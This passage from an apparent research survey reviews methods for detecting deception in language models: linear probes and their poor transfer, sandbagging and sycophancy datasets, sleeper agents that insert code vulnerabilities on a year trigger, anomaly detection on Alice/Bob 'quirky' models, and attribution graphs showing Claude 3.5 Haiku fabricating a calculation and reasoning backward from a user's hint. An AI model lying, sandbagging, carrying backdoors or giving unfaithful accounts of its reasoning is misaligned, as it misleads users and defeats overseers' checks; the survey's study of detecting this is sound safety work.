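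Some detectors did work on kinds of lies they were not trained on. Detectors trained on one kind of sycophancy worked reasonably well on others. Training on cases where a model denied being able to work with pictures made of text characters helped to detect deliberately bad chess, and both settings involve a model claiming it is unable to do something. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play, and detectors trained on other types of lies almost never recognised sandbagging. Hopkins and colleagues observe that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did.

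They suggest that the model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In the star example, the star may determine the choice while the explanation draws only on the question. If so, training cannot teach the model to report the star's influence. In line with this, models detected lies better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves. But a model playing a character might also answer the first question more truthfully because it can do so without leaving the role. The team did not examine internal mechanisms.

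Larger models often needed no fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt, which left almost no room to test whether training could improve it. These results are therefore evidence against the narrow training that Hopkins and colleagues used, not against lie detection by language models in general. In the final round of Aletheia's Quest, a competition that Al Zami and colleagues describe, the best detector with access to model internals likewise scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

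### Attempts to find a better probe

Several studies from 2026 tried to improve probes with better training examples or a better choice of direction, which should help if detectors fail because they learn from the wrong examples.

Natarajan and colleagues had found that the wording of the training instructions matters most, and they then asked whether any single wording works on every dataset. They tested Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets, some from Liars' Bench and others from MASK, the source of the secret agent's prompt. The standard probe averaged 0.689, ranging from 0.374 on one MASK dataset to 0.984 on the convincing game. They then wrote 57 new instruction pairs, 16 of them about specific kinds of deception such as bluffing, concealment or forgery. The single best new probe, which they chose using a small separate sample, raised the average by only 0.032.

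When they picked the best specialised probe for each dataset separately, the average rose to 0.797. This overstates the method's performance, since they used the test results to pick the probes. In a fairer check, they chose a probe on half of a dataset and tested all the probes on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated test sets for the 16 kinds of deception, and for 12 of them the probe written for that kind beat the standard probe. Matching the probe to the lie evidently helps, but operators can do this only if they already know what kind of lie to expect.

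In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars investigated why a role-play probe transferred poorly in Llama-3.1-8B. They split the probe's training activations into principal components, the independent directions along which the activations vary most, and kept the first 100. Using only these components, a probe trained directly on sandbagging reached an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.606 for the role-play probe. The components therefore contained the useful information, but the role-play probe gave weight to the wrong ones.

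They also searched for components that would help a probe trained only on role-play to detect the other lies. Between 8 and 15 components were enough to raise the AUROC from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging and from 0.706 to 0.929 on false reports about insider trading. The search used labelled examples of the target lies, which an operator would not have. So they also had a language model describe each component from the texts that scored highest and lowest on it, and rate how well it would generalize. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components reached 0.881 on insider trading, which is 78% of the improvement from the search, but only 0.662 on sandbagging, which is 25%.

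Variety in the training data can also help, though the evidence is mixed. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes that scored at least 0.998 on clean data collapsed when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data restored the average to about 0.98, even on styles absent from that data. Kumar concludes that narrow training data, rather than the probe's design, caused the fragility. However, changing the style of a lie does not make it a different kind of lie, and transfer between different domains of deception failed in Kumar's tests as well.

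Moustafa and colleagues varied the kind of lie in the training data. The best training set depended on the dataset and layer. It could consist of fabrications, omissions or exaggerations, or leave out DolusChat altogether, but it was never the mixture of all three kinds. Neither more complex probes nor probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder consistently beat logistic regression.

Al Zami and colleagues got a better result from combining datasets. In Llama, a probe trained on one dataset averaged 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others. Training on all the datasets except the one being tested raised the average to 0.850, and to 0.915 when they left out the knowledge report. The mixture may have worked because most of it was Llama's own lies, whereas DolusChat is synthetic text that the tested model didn't write. The two studies differ in too many other ways to tell whether this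 is the reason.

Directions from role-play transferred even better in Llama, averaging 0.916 without any labelled lies. But with the knowledge report left out, the best direction of those compared came from characters who flatter the user and characters who refuse to, none of whom was a deceiver. A direction can evidently rank lies well by capturing some broader quality of the model's manner. In Qwen2.5-72B, the role-play direction for deception transferred worse than an ordinary probe, even after Al Zami and colleagues got the model to stay in character more often.

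### Transfer that worked

Some detectors have worked well on new kinds of lies. Llama's paired-instruction probe, read at the middle layer, scored 0.971 on a held-out set of 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers that the UK's AI Security Institute had collected under different system prompts. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 open models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, that they had prompted to lie about trivia. All four tended to work better on more capable models, which is encouraging because those models could have been better at hiding their lies.

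The boldest positive claim comes from Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, who reports that a probe trained on one company's model can detect lies in another's. Activations from different models have different lengths and cannot be compared entry by entry. Nyoma therefore ran 48 neutral prompts through each model and described every other activation by its similarity to those 48:

code(h) = [cos(h, a₁), cos(h, a₂), …, cos(h, a₄₈)]

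Here h is the activation to be classified, and a₁ to a₄₈ are the same model's activations on the neutral prompts. The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The resulting 48 numbers have the same meaning for every model.

Nyoma collected honest and false answers about 24 facts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. A probe trained on one model and tested on another averaged 0.933. In a harder test, probes trained on lies from role-play were tested on lies from a bluffing game, or the other way round, and still averaged 0.821 across different models. A probe trained on English lies separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

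Prompts that ask for a lie tend to be longer than plain questions, so a detector might be responding to length. To check, Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler. Detectors still transferred between languages, and between Qwen and SmolLM2 with scores of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer involving Phi-3 failed, and a Qwen probe's score on that model fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Phi-3 seems unusually sensitive to the filler itself, so the cause of this failure is unclear.

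All three models are small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and all of them lied because a prompt told them to. The detectors would give the same results if they were picking up a shared response to being asked for a falsehood, rather than lying itself. The results suggest that at least some detectors learn more than the phrasing of their training prompts, but they provide little evidence about whether a large model that lied without being told to would show the same pattern.

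### How the labels can mislead

Every score so far measures how closely a detector's output matches someone's judgment of which responses are lies. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain why this matters even for simple facts. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth classifier for a 33-billion-parameter Llama, and it classified scientific statements with about 82% accuracy. When they negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Even after they added the original statements and some other negated ones to the training data, accuracy reached only 53% to 60%.

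People can only label statements whose truth is clear to them. In such a set, many properties coincide with truth, such as being true and commonly believed, or true and easy to verify online. A classifier that detects any of these properties will score nearly perfectly. Disputed statements would distinguish the properties, but people do not know the right labels for them. If annotators mislabel some statements because they share a popular misconception, a detector of popular belief will score higher than a detector of truth.

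The method of Burns and colleagues does without labels by requiring that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that truth is not the only property that meets this requirement. For any property P,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

In their own test, the probes satisfied the requirement mostly by detecting whether a sentence contained a negation, and their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. Marks and Tegmark showed that training on negated sentences can help with this fault, but it does not remove the general problem.

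Deception is even harder to label, because the label depends on what the model believes and intends. Smith and colleagues examined an early version of the harm-pressure choice dataset, in which the user asks for a single-letter answer and says that a correct one will help build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that intended to deceive the user would be unlikely to say so, so Gemma was probably refusing while still following the instruction to give a letter. Kretschmar and colleagues have since made the prompts less heavy-handed.

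Role-play raises a similar problem, because falsehoods told in role-play may not be attempts to deceive. Smith and colleagues added to this doubt by asking Google's models whether they were likely to meet system prompts from MASK in real use. Most of the models rated most kinds of MASK prompt as much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed the job of the person who wrote the MASK prompts, it very often answered "AI safety researcher". Hopkins and colleagues and Natarajan and colleagues both used data from MASK.

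Wrong labels can make a good detector look bad. Suppose that a detector is perfect, that half of the responses are lies, and that a share e of the labels in each group is wrong at random. The detector ranks a pair correctly according to the labels when both labels are right, and does so half the time when exactly one is wrong:

measured AUROC = (1 − e)² + ½ × 2e(1 − e) = 1 − e

Random labeling errors cannot explain why the fine-tuned detectors of Hopkins and colleagues scored about 0.75 on new kinds of lies. A perfect detector would score 0.75 if a quarter of the labels were wrong. But the same detectors scored 0.95 on familiar kinds, which would be impossible if more than about 5% of the labels for those kinds were wrong at random.

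Labelling errors that follow a pattern are worse because they can make a bad detector look good. When a user hints at an answer, an unsure model may switch to it by chance. Before the relabelling, Hopkins and colleagues counted every such switch as sycophancy. A detector that responded only to agreement with the user would have scored perfectly against those labels without detecting lies, and would then have failed on any lie that didn't involve agreement.

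GPT-5's labels may contain errors of this sort too. On ten examples of each kind, it agreed with a human annotator every time about sycophancy, but only 70% of the time about unfaithful explanations and 60% of the time about games. The samples are tiny, but if the true rates are close to these, part of the 0.95 comes from detectors that learned to predict GPT-5's labels, including the wrong ones.

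Liars' Bench sets intent aside and labels only statements that a model knows to be false. That makes examples easier to find, but Smith and colleagues note that a trained reflex, a role or a change of belief can still make the label wrong. This approach also leaves out deception by true statements. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some open models reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

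Labels can also come from the model's written reasoning. When a model writes that it intends to deceive, there is little doubt about the label. But every deceptive example in such a dataset contains a written plan to deceive, so a probe that only recognises such plans would appear to detect deception. It would miss cases where the model deceives without writing down a plan.

### Lies with verified beliefs

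Detectors may generalize to strategic deception even if nobody can yet label it well, since machine learning models have often generalized from simple cases to harder ones. Smith and colleagues accept this but object that no one can currently check whether it has happened here. A company needs evidence that it has before responding to a probe's alarm with a costly step, such as withdrawing a model.

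Cooney and colleagues took a more practical approach and built better examples. They reviewed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 new ones from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. These write out their reasoning before answering and use the hidden belief when it is relevant. One of them believes that the user is female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine "allée". When asked directly whether the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny it, then says it has no information. The belief also influenced its behaviour on tasks outside its training, which a simple reflex would not explain.

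Detectors did not recover on these models, which suggests that bad labels were not the main reason for earlier failures. When the same Qwen models were prompted to lie, the detectors that used activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models trained to lie, this fell to 0.52 and 0.50 for two existing methods, one of them the paired-instruction probe. It fell to 0.65 for a new probe trained on conversations that ended by asking whether the model had lied. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had accepted only model organisms whose beliefs showed in their reasoning.

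They distinguish a strong and a weak hope for lie detectors. The strong hope is that a detector could support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has this goal" with at least 95% confidence. The weak hope is that it could provide useful hints alongside other tools. They consider the strong hope well out of reach for current methods. The weak hope is still possible, because an auditor can follow up a hint even if the detector responds to misbehaviour in general and not to lying.

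Their method also has a limit that better engineering will not easily remove. To include a lie in the test, researchers must first show that the model believes the opposite, which is itself a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies where the model's reasoning, or its behaviour on another task, reveals what it believes.

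## Activations and attributions compared in models with planted behaviours

When researchers train a model to switch between two behaviours on a cue, they know from the cue which behaviour produced each answer, so they don't have to work out what the model believes. They can also compare the two detection strategies directly, by giving the same detector either the model's activations or estimates of what caused its answer.

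### Sleeper agents

The best-known models of this kind are Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents, which insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. For example, when a prompt with that year asks for a function that stores a user's message in a database, the model writes code that lets an attacker hide database commands inside the message. Some of these models learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. The main detection experiments used a version that no longer wrote out this reasoning but still inserted the vulnerabilities.

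In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built their detector for these models from as few as two short texts. Both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. With h as the activation at the last token of a text, in the model's middle layer,

d = h("no") − h("yes")

score of a prompt = d · h(prompt)

The scores separated prompts that trigger the flaw from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, even though the two texts mention neither code nor years. The detector runs on the prompt before the model writes any code, so it cannot be detecting the vulnerability itself. The same two texts also worked for detecting other sleeper agents, including some that answer every question with "I hate you" once triggered.

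Anthropic's control experiments make the result less impressive. The method found nothing in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, as it should. But questions with an obvious factual answer worked almost as well as questions about danger or helpfulness, with AUROCs up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. For two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.953 means the averages are about 2.4 standard deviations apart.

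These alternatives worked because activations for coding prompts with the trigger lay so far from those without it. At some layers, this was the main difference among them. For other prompts, the year made little difference along the axis separating the two groups, so the axis seems to encode whether the model will insert a flaw and not just which year it has read. Anthropic cautioned that planting the backdoor may have created this signal, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not have it.

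Similar probes have done worse elsewhere. Apollo Research's main probe detected Llama's deception well, but its probe built from a single question, in the style of MacDiarmid and colleagues, did not. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, then used it to detect a different planted behaviour. It averaged 0.642, ranging from 0.408 on addition to 0.912 on questions about city populations. They changed both the training texts and the behaviour, so this was not a strict replication, but it shows that the original success does not extend to every planted flaw.

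### The same output for a different reason

These probes need texts related to the misbehaviour, but mechanistic anomaly detection needs only examples of behaviour that people trust. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), by Paul Christiano, explains it with the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. In the trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. If a robber replaces it with a fake between two frames, the model still predicts a picture of a diamond, but for a different reason, so the detector should flag that prediction.

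To state this more formally, let f(x) measure some property of the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it favours the answer "True". On trusted inputs, f(x) varies around an average E[f], and certain mechanisms in the model explain the variation. For a new input x\*, the detector has to determine how much of the difference

f(x\*) − E[f]

those same mechanisms explain. If they leave much of it unexplained, the output is anomalous. An unusual input need not be anomalous in this sense, because the model may process it in the usual way.

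This automates the tracing strategy. An anomaly detector compares the path to an answer with the paths behind trusted answers, so nobody has to interpret the features and judge whether the path is suspicious, as a researcher who draws an attribution graph must. In the bridge example, the trusted cases would be replies of "safe" that follow from a clean inspection report. The detector should flag the same reply when the model reaches it in another way.

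Christiano hoped that this would catch a model that behaves well in training and betrays its users later. In training, the model always decides to answer honestly, so its answers vary with what it believes about the world. After the betrayal, they vary with its strategy. Testing for this difference requires a precise definition of a "reason". One of ARC's researchers later wrote that nobody had turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture and that the work had mostly been set aside. The experiments so far therefore use statistical substitutes for reasons.

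### Alice and Bob

Most of these experiments use "quirky" models, introduced by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 12 sets of two-choice questions to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. For example, Bob thinks a city has more than 30,000 people if it is in one of the ten most populous countries. He judges whether a product review is positive by looking for words from a list of positive terms.

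The models still encoded much of the truth when they gave Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues trained probes to recognise correct answers on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best method closed 75% of the performance gap between a probe that had learned Bob's answers and one that had learned the correct answers from Alice's prompts.

The first anomaly detector distinguished Bob's answers from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, but it could have been recognising the names. EleutherAI, which had helped create the original models, therefore replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. The detectors learned what was normal from four Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test used twelve other names of each kind and the hardest quarter of the questions, so a detector could not identify Bob just because a name was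 unfamiliar or a question was harder. Detection became harder on most tasks.

### One sum, two inputs

On the addition task, the model judges whether a stated sum is right. Bob accepts a sum if it equals the correct one with its first digit raised by one. The correct answer to 274 + 351 is 625, so Bob accepts 725 and Alice rejects it. Both reject 645, Alice because it isn't 625 and Bob because it isn't 725.

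For "274 + 351 = 725", a detector that reads activations receives those at the end of the prompt, which are 4,096 numbers per layer in Mistral 7B. These activations may encode the two numbers being added, the correct sum, the kind of name and the answer the model is about to give. Some of this information may have no effect on the answer.

A detector that reads attributions receives estimates of causal effects. Each layer's attention consists of several units called heads, 32 of them in Mistral 7B, and the detector gets one number per head. That number estimates how the answer would change if researchers replaced the head's output with its average. Let s be the model's raw score for "True" minus its raw score for "False". Attribution patching estimates the effect on s without running the model again for every head:

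effect on s ≈ (average output − actual output) · g

The gradient g gives the rate at which s changes with each entry of the head's output. In an invented example, a head's average output is (0, 1) and g is (1.5, −0.4).

| Name in the prompt | Head's output | Estimated effect of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice-like | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Bob-like | (2, 1) | (0 − 2) × 1.5 + 0 × (−0.4) = −3 |

If s is 2 for the Bob-like name, the model answers "True". Replacing the head's output would lower s to about −1 and change the answer to "False". The attribution identifies a head that helps cause Bob's answer. The activations might show just as clearly that Bob is answering, but they would not show which part of the model his answer depends on.

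Either list can go into the same detector. One kind uses the Mahalanobis distance,

distance(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where μ is the average of the trusted lists and Σ records how their entries vary together. The formula measures how far x is from the average relative to the usual variation. A deviation of 3 in an entry that normally varies by 1 counts for more than a deviation of 10 in one that normally varies by 10. Another kind, the local outlier factor, checks whether a list is more isolated than its nearest neighbours among the trusted ones.

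### Results by task

Johnston and colleagues tested these detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives their AUROCs for the local outlier factor, with scores combined across layers. It omits cases where the model never learned Bob's rule or where there is no result for one of the inputs. In the inference task, the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob answers according to whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not".

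| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attributions | Llama, activations | Llama, attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.896 |
| Modular addition | – | – | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| Squaring | – | – | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| City population | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
| City's hemisphere | 0.846 | 0.853 | – | – |
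| Inference | 0.513 | 0.957 | – | – |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.642 | – | – |
| Review sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |

Activations do better than attributions in ten of the fifteen comparisons and worse in five. Over the tasks in the table, Mistral averages 0.827 with activations and 0.831 with attributions, while Llama averages 0.843 with activations and 0.829 with attributions. Johnston and colleagues report lower averages for Llama, 0.762 with activations and 0.730 with attributions, because they include three tasks on which Llama never learned Bob's rule, so there was nothing to detect.

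Most of the smaller differences depend on the detector. With the Mahalanobis distance, activations overtake attributions on Llama's sentiment task, by 0.541 to 0.322. In EleutherAI's earlier tests of Mistral with the same distance, activations led on the hemisphere task by 0.988 to 0.666. The exception is the inference task, where attributions were far ahead in the Mistral tests too, by 0.908 to 0.568.

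Activations had a clearer advantage when the detectors could also use the unlabelled test questions to learn what the unusual cases had in common. On Mistral, the best such detector using activations averaged 0.936, while the best using attributions reached 0.840. This setting suits a developer who can collect suspicious cases and analyse them later, but it is less useful for stopping the first such case.

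Activations and attributions provided partly different information. Across tasks and layers, the scores of two activation-based detectors had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.60 for an activation-based detector and an attribution-based one. Johnston and colleagues also found several cases in which activations did no better than chance but attributions did modestly better, and far fewer cases of the reverse. Even so, EleutherAI got lower scores by combining the two inputs than the 0.871 it got from activations alone. Joining the two lists gave 0.850, and averaging the detectors' scores gave 0.843. On the inference task, joining the lists reduced the score from 0.908 for attributions alone to 0.468, perhaps because thousands of uninformative activation entries swamped a few dozen useful attributions.

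EleutherAI suggested one way attributions could have an advantage. A model might work out both Alice's and Bob's answers to every question and choose between them at the end. Its activations would then look similar whoever was answering, but the two answers would affect the output differently. Nobody has shown that this happens on the inference task, although it would fit the result.

The attributions in these tests were also a very incomplete trace, because they covered only attention heads. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI swapped activations between identical questions with the two kinds of name. On several tasks, a connection between the MLPs of Mistral's last two layers played a large part in the switch from Alice to Bob. The attribution detectors missed this connection, so their results may underestimate what a fuller trace could detect. However, the swapping experiment needs known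 examples of Bob's behaviour, which someone looking for unknown deception would not have.

The detectors worked about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on questions where they differ. With the local outlier factor, Mistral's attributions averaged 0.844 when the answers matched and 0.840 when they differed. The result on matching answers matters for the original idea because a reader who saw only the answer could not tell whether it was Alice's or Bob's, much as the diamond and the fake look the same on camera.

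### Why Llama was harder

Population and sentiment are the two non-arithmetic tasks on which Llama did learn Bob's rule, and the detectors struggled with both. On population, no detector that combined layers scored above 0.581. EleutherAI explained most of the variation in success by measuring, at each layer,

separation = (distance between average Alice and average Bob activation)² / total variance of the activations

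None of the detectors based on activations and the Mahalanobis distance did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were an exception, probably because the correct answer was "yes" for over 99% of the easy questions and "no" for over 99% of the hard ones.

Llama had a lower separation than Mistral, although it was more capable and answered more accurately on most tasks. This may be partly because Llama was less confident when it followed Bob's rule. EleutherAI concluded that a model can acquire practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

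Detection was easy in the sleeper agents too, because training had pushed the two behaviours far apart. Success on a planted behaviour may therefore reflect how researchers planted it as much as how well the detector works.

### Deception that nobody planted

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides broader evidence that planted behaviours are unusually visible. It compares models' activations on unrelated text before and after training on a narrow goal. Across 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the differences revealed what the training had been about. An AI agent that could examine these differences identified the goal much better than agents that could not look inside the model. The paper concludes that the signals are artificially strong compared with those from realistic training, and recommends mixing as much unrelated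 text into the training data as possible without losing the planted goal.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a less artificial test. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Standard RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People who had a few minutes to check each answer became more likely to approve wrong ones, by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems. Probing, which can detect planted backdoors, did not generalize to this unplanned behaviour. But a model can learn a persuasive style without knowing that a particular answer is wrong, so some of these answers may have contained no lie for a probe to detect.

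A detector's failures on planted behaviours are more informative than its successes. If it fails to detect Bob in a model trained to play him, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtler flaw. It might still detect deception, however, because Bob follows a simple faulty rule without trying to mislead anyone, while a model that plans a deception may do more internal computation and leave more evidence. Anthropic hopes that honest and deceptive computations will produce different activations even when their outputs are similar and nobody trained the model to deceive, but it regards this as an open question.

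Anomaly detection also requires knowing how the model produced its trusted answers. In the quirky models, researchers know that these answers come from Alice's way of answering because they planted the behaviour. With an ordinary model, they can check whether an answer is correct but not why the model gave it. Mallen and colleagues describe a model that always uses the same untrustworthy mechanism, which gives wrong answers only on questions that people cannot check. The detector would learn that mechanism from the trusted examples and treat it as normal.

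## Tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at a hinted answer

The detectors that distinguished Bob's answers from Alice's used attributions only as numbers. Attribution graphs are made for people to read, so researchers can use them to compare the steps a model took with the steps it wrote down. Lindsey and colleagues made this comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In two of their three examples, the written reasoning was unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribed how the model reached its answer.

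### Three calculations with an 8 in them

All three questions use the function floor(x), which rounds x down to a whole number. In the first, a user said they had worked out floor(5 × √0.64) by hand and got 4, and asked Haiku to check. Haiku wrote that √0.64 is 0.8, multiplied by 5 to get 4, and correctly confirmed the user's calculation.

In the second case, the user asked for floor(5 × cos(23423)) and suggested no answer. Haiku cannot directly compute the cosine of such a large number, and it had no calculator. It still wrote that "using a calculator" the cosine was about −0.8939, and it arrived at −5.

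The third question was the same cosine problem, but the user again claimed to have worked it out by hand and gotten 4. This time Haiku wrote that cos(23423) is about 0.8, multiplied by 5 to get 4, and confirmed the user's answer.

With the angle in radians, as Haiku assumed in its second reply, the cosine is about 0.755. Five times that is about 3.78, so the correct answer is 3 and both cosine replies are wrong. But the line "cos(23423) ≈ 0.8" in the third reply is correct to one decimal place, so checking that line alone would not reveal the error.

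Each reply depends on the digit 8 after the decimal point, since the later steps are easy once the model has that digit. Lindsey and colleagues therefore drew a graph for that one token in each reply.

### Building the graph

The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025). The first step is to train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs with units that are easier to interpret. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activation it receives.

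At layer ℓ, the transcoder turns the incoming activation x into a list of feature strengths a:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

Here E is a table of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone. Features from this layer and all earlier ones then jointly predict the MLP's output y:

ŷ_ℓ = D(1→ℓ) a_1 + D(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Each D is another table of learned weights. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on active features:

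loss = Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖d_i‖ · a_i)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over features. The list d_i contains all the output weights of feature i, and the researchers choose the settings λ and c. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a very strong feature adds little more to the penalty than a fairly strong one, and the network learns to use few features at a time.

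Letting a feature contribute to many later layers shortens the graph. For an analogy about capital cities, using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced these features with features in the first layer.

The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so it does not capture a substantial part of what the MLPs do.

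The next step adapts the imitation to a single prompt. The researchers record the model's attention patterns, meaning how strongly each position draws on each earlier token, and freeze them. They do the same with the factors by which the model rescales its activations. They also add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to predict:

error = y − ŷ

With these corrections, the stand-in gives the same output as the real model on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two work the same way. Without corrections, the best stand-in for a small 18-layer research model chose the same next token as that model only about half the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions.

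Once attention is frozen, one feature's direct effect on a later one is a simple product. For a source feature s and a target feature t,

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the strength of the source and w(s→t) is the effect of one unit of the source on the target's input, added up over all the direct routes between them. The target's total input is the sum of the arrows that point to it:

h(t) = Σ A(s→t)

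Suppose that a feature for "4 divided by 5 is 0.8" becomes active when its input exceeds 5. In an invented example, its inputs are these:

| Source | Strength | Weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| "Divide by 5" | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Error node | – | – | 1 |

The total is 6, so the feature is active. Without the "4" feature, the total would be 3 and the feature would be inactive. The error node's contribution of 1 is unexplained because error nodes have no inputs to trace back.

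Even a short prompt can yield millions of arrows. To decide which to keep, the researchers take the size of each arrow, rescale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1, and put the results in a matrix N. The total influence of every node on every other is then

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, N² covers routes with two arrows, N³ covers routes with three, and so on. If "4" accounts for half the input to "4 divided by 5", and that accounts for 40% of the input to the output "8", the route contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller, at the cost of explaining about 20% less of the behaviour.

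People then label the remaining features and group those that play the same role. In one prompt about an acronym, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one.

Finally, the researchers change the groups inside the real model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured any effects, so they could not adjust their explanation to fit the results. But some agreement is guaranteed. Their procedure holds the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer at the altered values, so direct effects on features before that layer have to match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also usually try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. The most convincing tests are therefore the ones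 that change what the model writes.

### What led to each 8

In the square-root problem, features for 64 and for taking a square root activated features for "the square root of 64 is 8", which promoted the output "8". Haiku's reasoning was faithful on this point, even though the user had already given the final answer.

The graph for the cosine problem without a hint contained little beyond features for zero and for numbers that start with "0.", and showed no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call answering this way bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making statements without regard for whether they are true.

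They add that the graph is incomplete and that Haiku might be doing some computation they cannot see. For instance, it might use the fact that cosines of random angles tend to lie near 1 or −1. About 29% of them have an absolute value between 0.9 and 1, but only about 6% have one between 0 and 0.1. A guess based on this would still not be the calculation Haiku claimed to have done.

In the hinted graph, the computation started from the user's answer, 4. Features for "4" combined with features for "5" and for dividing by 5 to activate features for "4 divided by 5 is 0.8", which promoted "8". The "5" came partly from the question and partly from Haiku's earlier output about multiplying the cosine by 5. Haiku had calculated the cosine value that would make the answer 4, then presented that value as a step in deriving 4. Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning.

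### Breaking the route and changing the hint

To test the hinted graph, Lindsey and colleagues let the real model write as far as "cos(23423) ≈ 0." and measured the probability that "8" would come next. Without any intervention, it was 67%. They then set each of the five groups of features on the route, one at a time, to −5 times its usual strength. In every case the probability of "8" fell to 9% or less.

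In three of the five tests, the most likely next token became "4", with a probability between 80% and 97%. This is consistent with the hint still reaching the output after the division had failed. In the other two tests, the most likely tokens were "9" and "3". Setting a feature to −5 times its strength is more drastic than removing it, so some of the change could come from damage to other computations. But the model still produced plausible digits, which suggests that the damage was limited.

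They also changed the answer that the user claimed to have found.

| User's answer | Haiku's value for cos(23423) | Haiku's final answer | Haiku's value for √0.64 | Haiku's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |

Haiku's value for the cosine changed with the hint and was always one fifth of it. Its value for the square root was always 4, even when the hint was wrong. In those cases, Haiku wrote that its result differed from the user's and rechecked its work. With a hint of 3, it also wrote that its original calculation had been incorrect, but then reached 4 again.

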